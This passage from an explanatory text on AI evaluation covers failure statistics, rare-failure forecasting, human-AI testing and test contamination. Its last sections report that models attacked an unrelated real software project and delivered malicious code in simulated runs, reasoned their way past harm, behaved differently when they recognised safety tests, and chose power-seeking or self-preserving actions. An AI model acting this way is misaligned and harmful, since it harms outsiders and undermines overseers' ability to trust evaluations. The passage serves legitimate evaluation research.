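The blocked share can be misleading when models differ in how many cases they solve without the lure. Suppose a newer model solves 180 of the 200 cases without the lure and is blocked on 72 of them, again 40%. If it fails the other 20 with and without the lure, it has 92 failures in all, down from 105. Blocked cases have risen from 60 to 72, but only because the model solves more cases without the lure, which leaves more that the lure can block.

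The 30 additional cases may also be harder than the rest, and therefore easier to block. To compare the models fairly, the evaluator should calculate each one's blocked share using only the cases that both can solve without the lure. The report should still include total failures, because failures harm users whether or not the lure caused them.

#### The number of cases

To narrow the interval from 32–48% to 5 points on either side, the evaluator needs about 370 cases that the model can solve without the lure. If the model solves three quarters of all items without the lure, the evaluator needs to write about 490.

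Variations on one story do not count as separate cases. If each story has *m* versions, and the results on two versions of the same story have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* cases carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With five versions of each story and a correlation of 0.5, the 150 cases are worth only 50. The interval then widens to 26–54%. Forty different stories will usually reveal more than one story told forty ways, even though the second set is much easier to write.

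### Weighting failures by frequency and harm

A test made up mostly of atypical cases exaggerates how often a model will fail in use. To estimate the real rate, the evaluator multiplies each group's failure rate by that group's share of actual cases, then adds the products. Multiplying each product by the harm of a typical failure in that group shows which group's failures do the most harm overall. The following hypothetical figures describe a system that sorts 10,000 patients by urgency.

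| Type of case | Patients | Failure rate | Failures | Harm per failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9,400 | 1% | 94 | 1 | 94 |
| Usual symptom missing | 500 | 10% | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Guideline has changed | 90 | 30% | 27 | 2 | 54 |
| Rare emergency that looks minor | 10 | 60% | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.8% | 177 | | 698 |

The system is right 98.2% of the time. The rare emergencies account for only six of its 177 mistakes but 43% of the harm. Reporting only the average accuracy or the most common errors would hide these six mistakes.

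The harm weights are judgments, and they can determine the result. If a missed emergency counts as 10 instead of 50, its share of the harm falls from 43% to 13%, and the cases with a missing symptom become the main concern. The evaluator should publish the unweighted failure rates so that a hospital with different priorities or patients can recalculate the harm.

Reporting the worst group's failure rate beside the weighted average can reveal a weakness that the weighting might obscure. But the worst of many small groups tends to look bad by chance. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 20% in each of ten groups, and the test has 20 cases per group. The worst group will typically show a failure rate of about 35%. Before calling that group a special weakness, the evaluator should write new cases of the same type and test the system on them.

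### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A test with a few hundred cases can easily miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it counts every success the same. Jones and colleagues get more information by measuring how close the model came to failing.

Researchers ask the same question many times and measure how often the answer shows the unwanted behavior. They call this share the question's elicitation probability. If a question produces the behavior once in 1,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly miss it. The researchers then extrapolate from the questions with the highest probabilities to a larger set.

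Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one question in *n* reaches or exceeds. In their experiments, it often followed the rule

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* / *n*ᵏ,

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose one question in 100 has at least a 0.1% probability of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% probability. Between these two points, −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, it will be about 3.1 for one question in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 5% and 13%. The evaluator can thus expect a system that receives 100,000 questions to get one on which it fails about one time in eight, although no question in the test had a failure probability close to that.

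Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions on multiple-choice questions.

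Small probabilities add up, too. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

No single question is dangerous here, so removing the worst ones would hardly help.

The forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same source as the questions the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that source changes. Waymo could not have anticipated the effects of the San Francisco power cut from a forecast based on ordinary weekdays. The larger sets in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The method also requires a model that fails occasionally on repeated attempts at the same question. A brittle model may give the same right answer every time until one detail changes, then consistently give the same wrong answer, which leaves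 no small probabilities to extrapolate from.

Nobody running these experiments tried to forecast the Einstellung effect. An evaluator could do so by counting how often the model gives the familiar wrong diagnosis to each of many real patients. The forecast would help a hospital decide how many patients the system can safely assess without review, but it would not identify which patients are at risk.

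### Testing people and AI together

Many systems advise a person who makes the final decision. That person may catch the model's mistakes or follow a wrong answer they would have avoided alone. Testing the model by itself cannot show which happens.

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods studied this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each one, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Participants sometimes worked without AI and sometimes saw its estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both. Good performance meant more concern for the patients who had emergencies and less for those who did not.

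*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, but 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of more than 100% means that participants were more worried about safe patients than about those in danger.

Participants could easily judge some of these patients without AI, so they had the necessary knowledge, but the misleading prediction led them to misjudge similar patients. Adding the AI's notes made little difference, even when the notes did not support the prediction. Participants did not reliably recognize when the AI was wrong, so telling them to check its work may not be enough.

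An average would again hide the danger. As a rough illustration, suppose that a correct prediction improves performance by 60% and a misleading one reduces it by 108%. If one prediction in ten is misleading, the average change is

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 108% ≈ +43%.

The tool looks very helpful, yet for one patient in ten the nurse would do better without it. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each group separately. They also warn against relying only on repairs to the AI, because no test will find every weakness and a repair can introduce new ones.

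This study fits easily into the three-version design. Doctors would answer each atypical case alone, with a correct suggestion from the model, and with the model's actual wrong suggestion. The difference in doctors' error rates between the first and last conditions measures how often the model's brittleness leads them into error. Most participants in the nursing study were undergraduates, so experienced staff may respond differently, although the researchers say that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from the AI's mistakes.

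Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Nature Asia (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models for medical advice. They often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations had predicted these problems. Tests with real users are slow and expensive, so evaluators may want to test the model alone first, then test it with users on the cases it failed and a random sample of the others.

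### When the test becomes training data

Kim and colleagues published their 100 questions, which lets other researchers check them and test new models. It also exposes the questions to contamination.

Evaluators can publish a sample of the cases and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the published cases, it has probably seen them. But with 100 cases in each set and scores near 50%, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so this comparison would detect only a large leak. The private cases also become less secret when the evaluator sends them to a model on its developer's servers.

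Fresh cases help only if the lures are also new. A model could learn from the published examples that a swollen calf matters more than a history of asthma and then solve every private variation of that case, much as the Go programs learned only particular versions of the ring. Evaluators should therefore include some types of lure in each round that no earlier round used, and report the results for those types separately.

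### When the model recognizes the test

An evaluation case can be strange enough for a model to identify it as a test. For example, a model may treat a question about a patient without a brain as a likely trick and process it more carefully than an ordinary patient's file. Its score would then overstate how well it handles atypical cases in practice.

In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that allowed the same kind of attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and the newer Opus 5.5 in none.

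The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the apparent improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

Another kind of suspicion can distort the results in the opposite direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid if it thought real people could be harmed. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but the rate may be higher or lower on the real internet.

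The investigation also shows why evaluators should not rely on direct questions. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's notes to include evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. When they asked the model separately whether an attack would cause real harm, it usually said yes, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. This resembles blocked knowledge, though the cause may differ. The researchers suspect that the model's drive to finish the task biased its reasoning, because its bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed it to continue.

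*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to the lab Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior matters more than how often the model recognizes one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point. The report found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts examined, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, it gave little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it improved or worsened behavior.

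Evaluators can partly measure how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by running the same case with and without a sentence that identifies it as a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding such a sentence reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment. A small difference may mean that the model behaves the same way in tests and at work, or that it recognized the test without the sentence.

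More realistic cases reduce the problem. Evaluators can adapt them from records, keep the ordinary format of the work, and choose lures that appear in everyday files, such as a history of asthma. They should also give failures more weight than successes, because a model that finds the clot in a case that is obviously a test may have been looking for a trick. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model has said that its environment is simulated.
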